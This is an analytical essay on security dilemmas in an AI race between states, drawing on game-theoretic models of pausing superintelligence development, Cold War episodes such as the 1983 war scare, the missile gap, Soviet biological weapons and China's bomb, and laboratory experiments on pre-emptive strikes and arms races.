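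The table gives the results for a winner-takes-all contest in which both sides are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

| Contest | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: each pauses only if it expects the other to | *C* above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning | *C* below 1 | 1 to 3.7: frontrunner pauses, laggard races | *C* above 3.7 |

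Close rivals are held back by a lack of trust, as in the earlier example, and better evidence about each other's plans could remove that obstacle. When the capability gap is wide, evidence of the frontrunner's good faith doesn't help, because the laggard races precisely when it expects the frontrunner to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion.

The laggard is so stubborn because, in the model, somebody still wins after a mutual pause, and the odds are the same. A laggard with a 10% chance in a winner-takes-all contest therefore gives up almost nothing by gambling. Sharing the benefits would help by lowering the laggard's threshold, which would fall from 3.7 to about 2.3 if the loser got 30% as much as the winner. A treaty that stopped development altogether would be a different game, since it would freeze the gap and nobody would win.

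Other simplifications matter too. Both states consider losing control equally bad, each chooses only once, and a pause removes the danger completely. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain, while uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier.

The model shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest, contrary to what critics of a moratorium often assume. It can't show that governments now fear losing control of AI enough to stop. Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving that way, and point to open letters, the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proved safe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call for a ban. Most of this evidence comes from Western researchers and voters,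 but the model depends on how governments see the danger. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would pursue the right goals. They also cite a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

### What makes a spiral more likely

According to Jervis, how dangerous mutual fear becomes depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If it takes more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack, each side has to outspend the other to feel safe. If striking first also brings a large advantage, both sides have a reason to do so in a crisis.

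A belief that moving first brings an advantage is enough to produce this effect, even if it is false. In 1914 Europe's armies thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, and each knew that the others thought so too. When war came they rushed forward, but trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. The navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts would stop an attacking fleet.

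The other condition is whether defensive steps look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and what an aggressor builds reveals its intentions. Jervis combines the two conditions as follows.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive steps look alike** | Most dangerous, and close to Europe before 1914 | Some danger, but both sides can be fairly secure; the usual situation in history |
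| **They look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | Safest |

AI belongs in the top row, since the same chips and models serve civilian, defensive and offensive purposes, but its column is less clear. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could help attackers design biological weapons, or give one side a missile defence good enough to cancel the other's nuclear deterrent. They also report the opposing view that countermeasures would work and that spies would quickly erode any lead. As in 1914, leaders will act on untested beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage.

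Some hedges look more threatening than others. Jervis observes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret programme to build a powerful model could take others by surprise, so secrecy, which comes naturally to a weaker party, is especially likely to alarm the stronger one. Fixing flaws in one's own software is closer to building a fort, because it keeps intruders out and can't be used to break into anyone else's network. But even forts can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer come to their aid and would change their policies.

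The danger would be greatest if AI threatened nuclear forces. Qi warns that if a weaker side doubted its weapons would survive a first strike, it could face a choice between using them and losing them. As in Schelling's burglar example, each side's fear of being attacked could lead it to attack first, though the weaker party would be more likely to do so.

A story about the rival can also start a spiral by making each side think the other is less likely to hold back. Rendall and colleagues cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. They warn that China might start racing if that idea takes hold. In that case the stronger party's fear would start the spiral, and the weaker party's response would appear to confirm that fear. They add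 that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Any spiral that has begun is therefore still at an early stage.

### Weakness can also lead to accommodation

A frightened party may give way instead of hedging. If mutual racing in the worked example were worth −6 to the weaker side, because it would go bankrupt or lose a war, restraint would be better for it whatever the stronger side did. Jervis describes a related game, called Chicken, in which each side would like to exploit the other but fears a complete breakdown most, so a player who expects the other to stand firm has to back down.

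Weaker parties often accommodate stronger ones. Vietnam kept its complaints about China to itself for years while it depended on Chinese aid, and Womack treats deference as a normal part of stable unequal relationships. Most countries are far behind both China and the United States in AI, and few have started a crash programme to catch up. They buy or download other countries' models and worry about the terms.

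This suggests that a weaker party's fear is most likely to provoke hostility when the gap is moderate. A party that is very far behind can't hedge enough to frighten the stronger one, and a party that has nearly caught up has less to fear. China is a few months behind in models and much further behind in chips, so it has reason to worry but is still strong enough to race. Smaller states are more likely to accommodate the stronger party.

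Accommodation may not last. A stronger party that thinks its rival has no choice can keep asking for more, and the weaker party may eventually decide it has little left to lose by racing. Even if the stronger party asks for nothing more, it can't guarantee that its successors won't.

### Telling provocation from coincidence

A hostile response may follow a weaker party's hedge without being caused by it, because the stronger party might have acted the same way anyway. In the 2001 article, Jervis warns that conduct alone rarely settles whether the hedge was the cause.

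- **Timing.** The stronger party must have acted after it learned of the hedge, and in a way it hadn't already planned. A programme that it funded two years earlier can't be a reaction.
- **Private reasons.** In a true security dilemma, internal papers should show two frightened governments that regret the rivalry and are open to ways of easing it. Fear of being exploited should be a bigger obstacle to agreement than the disputes themselves.
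- **Treatment of other rivals.** Some historians argue that the United States would have opposed the Soviet Union whatever it did, because it was also hostile to the British Empire, its own wartime ally. If a stronger party treats meek and defiant rivals alike, hedging makes little difference.
- **The view from third countries.** If American leaders had invented the Soviet threat to justify their own expansion, Canadian and West European leaders should have been calmer about it. They don't seem to have been.
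- **Domestic motives.** Elections, lobbying and quarrels between ministries can all produce a tougher policy. If officials would have adopted it anyway and only used the hedge to sell it, the hedge wasn't the cause.
- **Response to restraint.** If fear is driving the stronger party, it should ease off, however suspiciously, when the weaker party stops hedging. An ambitious one will press its advantage.
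- **Cheap opportunities.** A party that wants only security should pass up gains that it doesn't need for its safety. Stalin probed for gains in Iran, Turkey and Korea and held back mainly where he expected strong Western resistance, which suggests more than fear.

Jervis concludes that Stalin's outlook and behaviour are enough to explain how the Cold War began, though it might have begun without them. But even good archives may not settle whether a state acted from fear or aggression, because the answer can depend on how far back one traces its motives. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 at first seemed to be a defensive move that Washington misread. Later research indicated a more aggressive motive, that Khrushchev wanted them partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin. But he cared about Berlin partly because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands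 and prop up a shaky East German government, and those aims came largely from fear.

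## What happened in earlier capability gaps?

The United States was the stronger side in all four cases below, although in the second it believed it was the weaker. Its rival was the Soviet Union in three of them and China in the fourth. Many American records are open, but the most important Soviet and Chinese ones are mostly closed, so historians know much more about what American officials saw than about what Soviet and Chinese leaders feared.

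### The Soviet war scare of 1981–83

By 1980 Soviet leaders thought the balance of power was turning against them. The United States had announced new missiles and bombers that could destroy Soviet missile silos. NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe, in response to the Soviet SS-20 missiles already aimed at it. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershings would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Pershing's range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 km.

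In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then made looking for signs of an attack their top priority. The effort was called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". These details come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

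RYaN included a computer model that used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data to score the Soviet Union's combined economic, military and political strength against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. KGB experts thought their country would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred the extra margin of 70. Below 40, they considered it dangerously inferior. By 1984, according to the board, the score had fallen to 45. The model measured only strength. Its users connected the score to American intentions because they had already assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might attack.

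KGB officers abroad were meant to look for more direct evidence. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles lists some of the proposed indicators: unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections to safety. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it, so the reports Moscow received could be more alarming than its officers' own views.

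In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises the findings of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board on the Soviet reaction. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, moved nuclear weapons to their delivery units by helicopter, and suspended almost all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

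Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw some of this and decided not to raise the American alert level. In a 1989 memo republished by the National Security Archive (2025), he asked what might have happened if American forces had begun a precautionary alert of their own.

Most American analysts didn't think the Soviet Union was afraid. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. This is the mistake Jervis described of assuming that one's peaceful aims are obvious to everyone.

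William Casey, the head of the CIA, was less sure. In June 1984 he sent Reagan a list of Soviet measures that included converting tractor factories to tank production, lengthening military service and no longer sending soldiers to help with the harvest. He argued that these steps cost too much to be bluster. This costly-signal reasoning is a fair argument against the propaganda theory, but it doesn't show whether the Soviets were acting from fear or ambition, because a government planning aggression would also want more tanks.

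The board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials. It concluded that some Soviet leaders had been genuinely afraid and that the 1984 estimates had understated the risk. A history published by the CIA (1997) also judged genuine fear to be closer to the truth than disinformation. The board's main criticism was of the analysts' method. It wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, estimate its likelihood, and then estimate the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Even someone who thought propaganda more likely in 1984 should have seen that ignoring a real fear of attack was the more dangerous mistake.

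#### How serious was it?

Miles thinks the near-disaster of November 1983 is a myth. He points out that most accounts of it go back to Gordievsky, and that historians who have used Warsaw Pact archives tend to be the most sceptical. His own evidence comes largely from those archives.

- East German officers knew the script of Able Archer in advance. Their report noted that the escalation to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation.
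- RYaN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had yet to be made. The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986.
- The Soviet Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It held none over Able Archer, and its next regular meeting dealt only with domestic business.
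- The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons.

The last point is weaker than it looks because, according to the board, most flights were grounded until the 10th. Miles also has to rely heavily on the archives of Soviet allies and on the memories of retired officials, who may not have known everything or may have wanted to deny a panic. Some Soviet evidence counts against his argument. In February 1984, a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff carried an article complaining that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that they were hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack. But the article may not reflect real fear, since officers also write such articles when they want a bigger budget.

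The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the fear of an attack that week from the fear of falling behind. There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared falling behind. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted superiority so as to "check us and then declare checkmate". This was a plausible reading of a government that was openly rearming to negotiate from strength, and Miles accepts that there was good reason to see American programmes as designed for fighting and winning a nuclear war. Evidence that anyone at the top expected a strike in November 1983 is thin. Some Soviet air units clearly took precautions, but their reasons are still uncertain.

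Soviet fear doesn't seem to have made the United States more hostile. American rearmament was already under way, and most analysts dismissed the fear instead of treating it as a threat. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended it. But in 1988 McFarlane recalled Reagan thinking that the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that it was best to ignore them either way. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

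### The missile gap of 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Less than six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. But according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the first Soviet ICBM was so unwieldy that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational location, and the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

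The error was possible because the West had little information about Soviet missiles. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and Western agencies had no well-placed spy in its missile programme for most of the 1950s. Analysts could watch test launches but had little idea how many missiles the factories were producing, so they guessed. In the 1960 estimate, the US Army and Navy predicted about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force predicted about 200. The Air Force would also gain most from a large Soviet missile force, since it would get much of the money for matching it. Politicians used leaked figures to try to discredit President Eisenhower.

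The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. dwkcommentaries' *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles, 1960-1962* reports that Khrushchev's son, at a 1992 conference, explained the boasting as a way to prevent an American attack. If so, the Soviet Union was trying to deter a stronger country, but the boasting made that country arm faster. After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

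The CIA's official histories blame the agency less than its critics do. The CIA's draft talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) accepts that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, its forecasts were lower than the Air Force's, and public alarm over Sputnik would have created pressure to build missiles regardless of the estimates.

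#### How Washington found out

The number of Soviet ICBM tests was the first useful clue. A panel of missile experts that met in August 1959 had expected 30 to 40 by then, but the Soviet Union had carried out 25. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, rather than as the crash effort American intelligence had assumed. The test count narrowed the range of sensible forecasts but couldn't establish how many missiles were deployed.

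To settle that, analysts had to rule out undiscovered missile bases, which required photographs of every place where a base might be. The U-2 spy plane could not cover that much ground. Eisenhower had also suspended its flights for 16 months, because of Soviet protests and in the hope of an arms agreement, and this concession helped to prolong an unfounded fear.

The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his Western handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs. US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers from 50–100 in June to 10–25 in September.

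Officials later disagreed about when they knew. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his superior, Robert McNamara, had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this in February, which embarrassed a president who had campaigned on the gap. But the official estimate in June was still cautious. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the new evidence took months to have an effect because it clashed so badly with what analysts expected and because Penkovsky's reliability was still so uncertain.

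#### What the Soviet side did next

On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Gilpatric gave a speech that made American nuclear superiority public, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric connected the speech to both Berlin and talks with NATO allies. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied within days that such threats did not frighten the Soviet Union. The following year, Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States.

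Both of the standard models of hostility can explain Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Military History Online's *Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes it to fear of the American arsenal and a wish to offset it. Air Force Magazine (2012) stresses Khrushchev's belief that Kennedy was weak and could be pushed around. These explanations are compatible, since Soviet inferiority gave Khrushchev a reason to act and his low opinion of Kennedy gave him hope of getting away with it. The long-running dispute over Berlin gave him another reason.

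Correcting the error did not reverse the American build-up. The CIA credits the new estimates with making weapons purchases more rational in 1962 and 1963, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Soviet leaders who worried about a large American lead in the mid-1960s were right, and their own boasting had helped create that lead.

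### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The government extended the decision to toxins three months later and then destroyed its stockpile. The sacrifice was small, since Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal and might, if they spread, give poor states a cheap way to kill on the same scale. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

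The Soviet Union expanded its own programme instead. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used new genetic engineering techniques to make germs more dangerous. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union was behind the West in molecular biology, and some of its leading scientists won money for their field by pointing to that lag and promising military results.

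Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or used for other work.

The disbelief had some basis. American laboratories went on studying dangerous germs for defensive purposes, and such work can look much like weapons research from outside. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The amount was tiny, but a suspicious Soviet official could reasonably have wondered what else the Americans had kept.

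The United States may also have encouraged the disbelief on purpose. The former diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about a secret American biological programme. In a related operation, which the journalist David Wise describes in *Cassidy's Run* (2000), an American sergeant posing as a traitor passed on documents about a nerve gas that American chemists had failed to make usable. Such schemes were meant to make Soviet scientists waste money on research that would lead nowhere. If Garthoff is right, the FBI was giving the Soviet Union reason to doubt a promise that other parts of the American government were keeping.

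It is unclear how much this mattered. No publicly available Soviet document shows that the false reports persuaded the leadership to expand the programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, the scientists and the military had their own reasons for wanting a larger programme, and a convention without inspections made cheating safe. Even if the leadership had believed Nixon, it might still have gone ahead, because the Soviet Union would then have been the only superpower with such weapons. Alibek's testimony is good evidence of what people inside the programme thought, but much weaker evidence of why the Politburo funded it.

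For years the United States saw little of this. It became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The scale of the programme became clear only after another Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Washington protested and pressed for access to the sites, but it did not go back to making biological weapons.

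### China's bomb

Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in early 1955. American officials had hinted at using theirs in the Korean War, and a crisis over islands held by Taiwan was under way. Soviet experts helped at first but left in 1960 as the two governments fell out, so China continued alone, facing a hostile United States and an unfriendly Soviet Union on its northern border.

Kennedy saw a Chinese nuclear bomb as a grave danger, because he thought China more reckless than the Soviet Union and expected the bomb to increase its influence in Asia. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration and Lyndon Johnson's considered ways to stop it, including air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev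 would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

Historians disagree about how close the United States came to attacking. Gordon Chang's *JFK, China, and the Bomb* (1988) presents Kennedy as seeking Soviet help for a strike. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, remembered the idea of a strike as talk that never became a serious plan. The instructions to Harriman show more than idle curiosity, but asking for Soviet views falls far short of ordering an attack.

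On 15 September 1964, Johnson's senior advisers decided, for several reasons, against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites. They preferred to let China carry out its test, but left open the possibility of striking the sites if war broke out for some other reason.

- A Chinese bomb would change little. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that American nuclear superiority was so great that China would be very unlikely to use its weapons unless its own territory came under serious attack.
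- A strike would only buy time. China could rebuild, and would have a stronger motive to do so.
- The United States could not be sure of finding everything. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium. When China tested it on 16 October 1964, it turned out to contain enriched uranium, so they had misjudged how far the uranium side of the programme had got.
- The political cost would be high. Without Soviet consent an attack could have led to a wider war, and it would have come weeks before an election in which Johnson was presenting himself as the candidate of restraint.

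On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It built a small arsenal slowly, and within eight years Nixon had visited Beijing. These events supported the planner's judgement, although American officials could not have known in 1964 that they would.

China's fear was well founded in this case. The United States had made nuclear threats and had discussed attacking China's nuclear sites. Building the bomb was a sensible precaution against that danger, but it also increased the danger for a few years.

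### How well do the cases fit?

In the chain described earlier, a weaker party takes precautions out of fear, and the stronger party reads them as hostile and responds in a way that seems to confirm the fear.

| | Was the weaker side afraid? | Did the stronger side see hostility? | Did it respond with hostility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **War scare** | Yes, of falling behind; expectation of an attack in 1983 is doubtful | Some, but most analysts saw propaganda | No, though rearmament continued |
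| **Missile gap** | Probably | Yes, it took the bluff for real strength | Yes, with a build-up that outlasted the error |
| **Biological weapons** | Officials distrusted the United States; the leaders' motives are unknown | Little, because the programme was secret | It protested but did not rearm |
| **China's bomb** | Yes, with good reason | Yes | It considered a strike and held back |

Only the missile gap fits completely, and even there American party politics and rivalry between the armed services were part of the cause. It is also the only case in which the United States thought it was behind. In 1964 the United States could wait, because both it and China knew that its lead was enormous. The contrast suggests that a stronger party's belief about the gap matters more than the gap itself, and that a leading party that fears being overtaken is more dangerous to provoke than one that feels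 secure. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but four cases are far too few to establish it.

These cases also make fear look more dangerous than it is. Historians write about episodes in which something alarming happened or nearly did, so a list of famous cases leaves out the many capability gaps that caused no trouble. Britain and France, for example, built nuclear weapons while far behind the Soviet Union, and neither provoked a Soviet attack.

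Choosing cases that stopped short of war has the opposite effect. In 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, fearing that an American oil embargo would cripple it. The United States had imposed the embargo in response to Japanese expansion, which Japan's leaders justified partly by their need for secure supplies. Including Japan would add a case in which a weaker party's fear ended in the war it expected, although Japan's ambition contributed at least as much as its fear.

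A fair test would take every pair of rivals with a capability gap of a certain size, whatever happened afterwards, and count how often fear led to hostility. There have been too few nuclear crises to do this well. Miles notes that with so few cases, reinterpreting one changes the overall picture. If his own account of Able Archer is right, for example, the best-known case in which a weaker party's fear is said to have almost started a nuclear war was not a near miss.

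## What have experiments and simulated crises found?

Unlike historians, experimenters can run the same confrontation dozens of times and change one thing, such as which player is stronger. But experiments are less realistic, because many of the players are students competing for small sums and survey respondents lose nothing if they misjudge China.

### Surveys in China and the United States

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people overlook how their own country's defensive moves look to the other side. They found evidence of this in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents.

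They also tested a popular remedy, having people consider the other country's point of view. This changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. It could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* also reports mixed results, from experiments in which nearly 5,000 Americans considered treaties with China or India.

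Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This suggests that talking points would not easily calm a rivalry. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of real changes in weapons or trade, because a survey prompt is a weak treatment.

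Womack's theory would predict the stronger reaction among Chinese respondents, but differences in schooling, news coverage or historical memory could also explain it. Comparing two countries can't separate these causes, and neither of the two-country studies varied the capability gap.

In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair from political elites and the general public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. That makes surveys of the public more relevant to governments, even though the public doesn't run foreign policy. It isn't direct evidence about China's leaders, however.

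### Senders and receivers

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Kai Quek, 2016) reports three experiments on costly signals. Quek gave some senders, chosen at random, more reason to stand firm in a dispute, and they were more willing to throw money away to prove their resolve, as signalling theory predicts. The receivers saw the sacrifice but didn't back down, although the senders had expected them to.

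When a signal fails in this way, the government that made a sacrifice to send it could draw the dangerous conclusion that its rival is bent on conflict, when the rival simply wasn't convinced. Quek's senders were trying to deter, however, so applying the result to reassurance is an extrapolation.

Politicians may be more receptive to signals than students are. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) presented members of the Israeli parliament with hypothetical crises and found that costly signals changed their view of a country's resolve. The size of the change depended on the politician's general outlook on foreign policy, not on military or political experience. But governments usually interpret signals in committees, and groups seem harder to persuade. In an experiment by Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025), groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals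 did and changed it less when they received new information.

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance directly, using a game Kydd designed. Two players choose twice whether to cooperate, with less at stake the first time. Neither knows whether the other is peaceful or hostile. In the second round, a peaceful player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for exploiting the partner, 0 for mutual refusal and −1 for being exploited. A hostile player gets 2 for exploiting the partner and 1 for mutual cooperation.

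The first round works as a signal only if its stakes are in the right range. If they are too low, hostile players will also cooperate so that they can exploit their partners in the second round. If they are too high, peaceful players won't risk cooperating. When *t*, the probability that the partner is peaceful, is below one half, these payoffs imply that the first-round stakes must be between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second-round stakes. In theory, then, even a player who sees only a 20% chance of a peaceful partner can offer a convincing signal, with first-round stakes between 40% and 67% of the later ones.

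Yoder and Haynes found that real players cooperated best at intermediate stakes, but much less often than the model predicts. Many pairs of peaceful players still ended up in costly competition. Low initial trust also did lasting damage, which shouldn't happen if the stakes are right. These results support the basic logic of reassurance but give pessimists good reason to doubt how much it can achieve.

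### Attacking out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) reduced Schelling's burglar problem to a game in which two people each have a button. Whoever presses first pays a small sum, makes the other player lose a larger one, and can no longer be attacked. If neither presses, both keep all their money, so the only thing either can gain by attacking is safety.

When both players had a working attack button, nearly half of them attacked. When the opponent had no way to attack, only one player in 26 did, so spite explains very few of the attacks. Players were no more likely to attack someone from a different group, but these were arbitrary groups that the experimenters had made up. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) confirmed with 176 participants that fear, not spite, drove the attacks. Halevy's *Preemptive strikes*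 found that raising the risk of attack led to more strikes, partly because it left players with less hope.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) extended the confrontation over many rounds and made an attack wipe out the victim's previous earnings and most future ones, while the attacker gained only protection. The researchers compared four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. Players strongly feared spite from each other, though they showed no pure spite themselves, and up to 80% attacked in some conditions. Trust between players could reduce the hostility considerably.

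These players were wrong to think that others wanted to hurt them for its own sake. But the danger was real, because almost half the players attacked, so someone who expected an attack had close to an even chance of being right.

In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play the button game across borders. In a second experiment, 127 American adults first watched real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. Those who saw a positive account attacked Chinese opponents less often, but Japanese opponents just as often. Those who saw a negative account became angrier about China's rise and more likely to attack. These results seem to conflict with Bell and Quek, whose reminder about trade had little effect. The interviews may have had more effect because they were more vivid than a survey prompt, but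 the sample of 127 was also small.

### When one player is stronger

In most of these games the two sides are equally armed. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, gave one player an advantage. They paired 228 students at an Australian university for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. For AU$1.50, a player with more rockets could strike, which wiped out the other's past earnings and 90% of future ones. A strike by the player with fewer rockets destroyed only that player, and a strike between players with equal numbers destroyed both.

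Because striking costs money and earns none, purely self-interested players who trusted each other to be rational would never strike or buy rockets, but the students behaved very differently.

| Version of the game | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
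| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

A lead of just half a rocket raised the share of pairs with a strike from 45% to 70%, although with so few pairs the difference is only just statistically significant. The weaker players can't have provoked most of these attacks by arming. The player who started ahead launched 17 of the 21 attacks. Nine of those came in the first round, before the weaker player could do anything, and three more hit players who had never bought a rocket, so at most five of the 17 were responses to a hedge. In the other four pairs, the leader neither armed nor attacked at first, and the weaker player overtook and destroyed the leader.

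So a strong player who attacked at once was being cruel but not entirely foolish. The restrained leaders in those four pairs lost everything.

Fifteen of the 21 attacks came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This only weakly supports the suggestion that a small or moderate gap is more dangerous than a wide one, because half a rocket was the only gap possible in the first round, when nine of the attacks took place.

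In the version with trade, players bargained each round over how to share AU$7. If they agreed, they received their shares instead of their lottery winnings, and they almost always split the money equally. A strike ended the bargaining permanently, and attacks fell by more than half. The stronger player attacked six times in this version, and in four of those cases the weaker one had armed first. Hiding the rockets also reduced attacks, since players couldn't tell whether a strike would be suicidal. But Abbink and colleagues hid strength only from players who started equal. They didn't test the situation most like AI, in which one side is ahead and neither knows by how much.

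#### A rival that is catching up

A stronger party may fear its rival's future strength more than its present strength. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) isolated that fear with a game in which the rising player could not attack. The main comparison involved 230 students in China. In each of two stages, the rising player offered the declining player a share of ten tokens, and the declining player could accept or fight. Fighting cost each side five tokens and gave the winner all 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

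Fighting early was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most ten tokens then and could not guarantee anything later, so theory predicts war every time, but the declining player fought in the first stage in 56.6% of cases. When Abbink and colleagues cut the declining player's initial chance of winning to 70%, fighting was worth only nine tokens and theory predicted no war, but 41% still fought.

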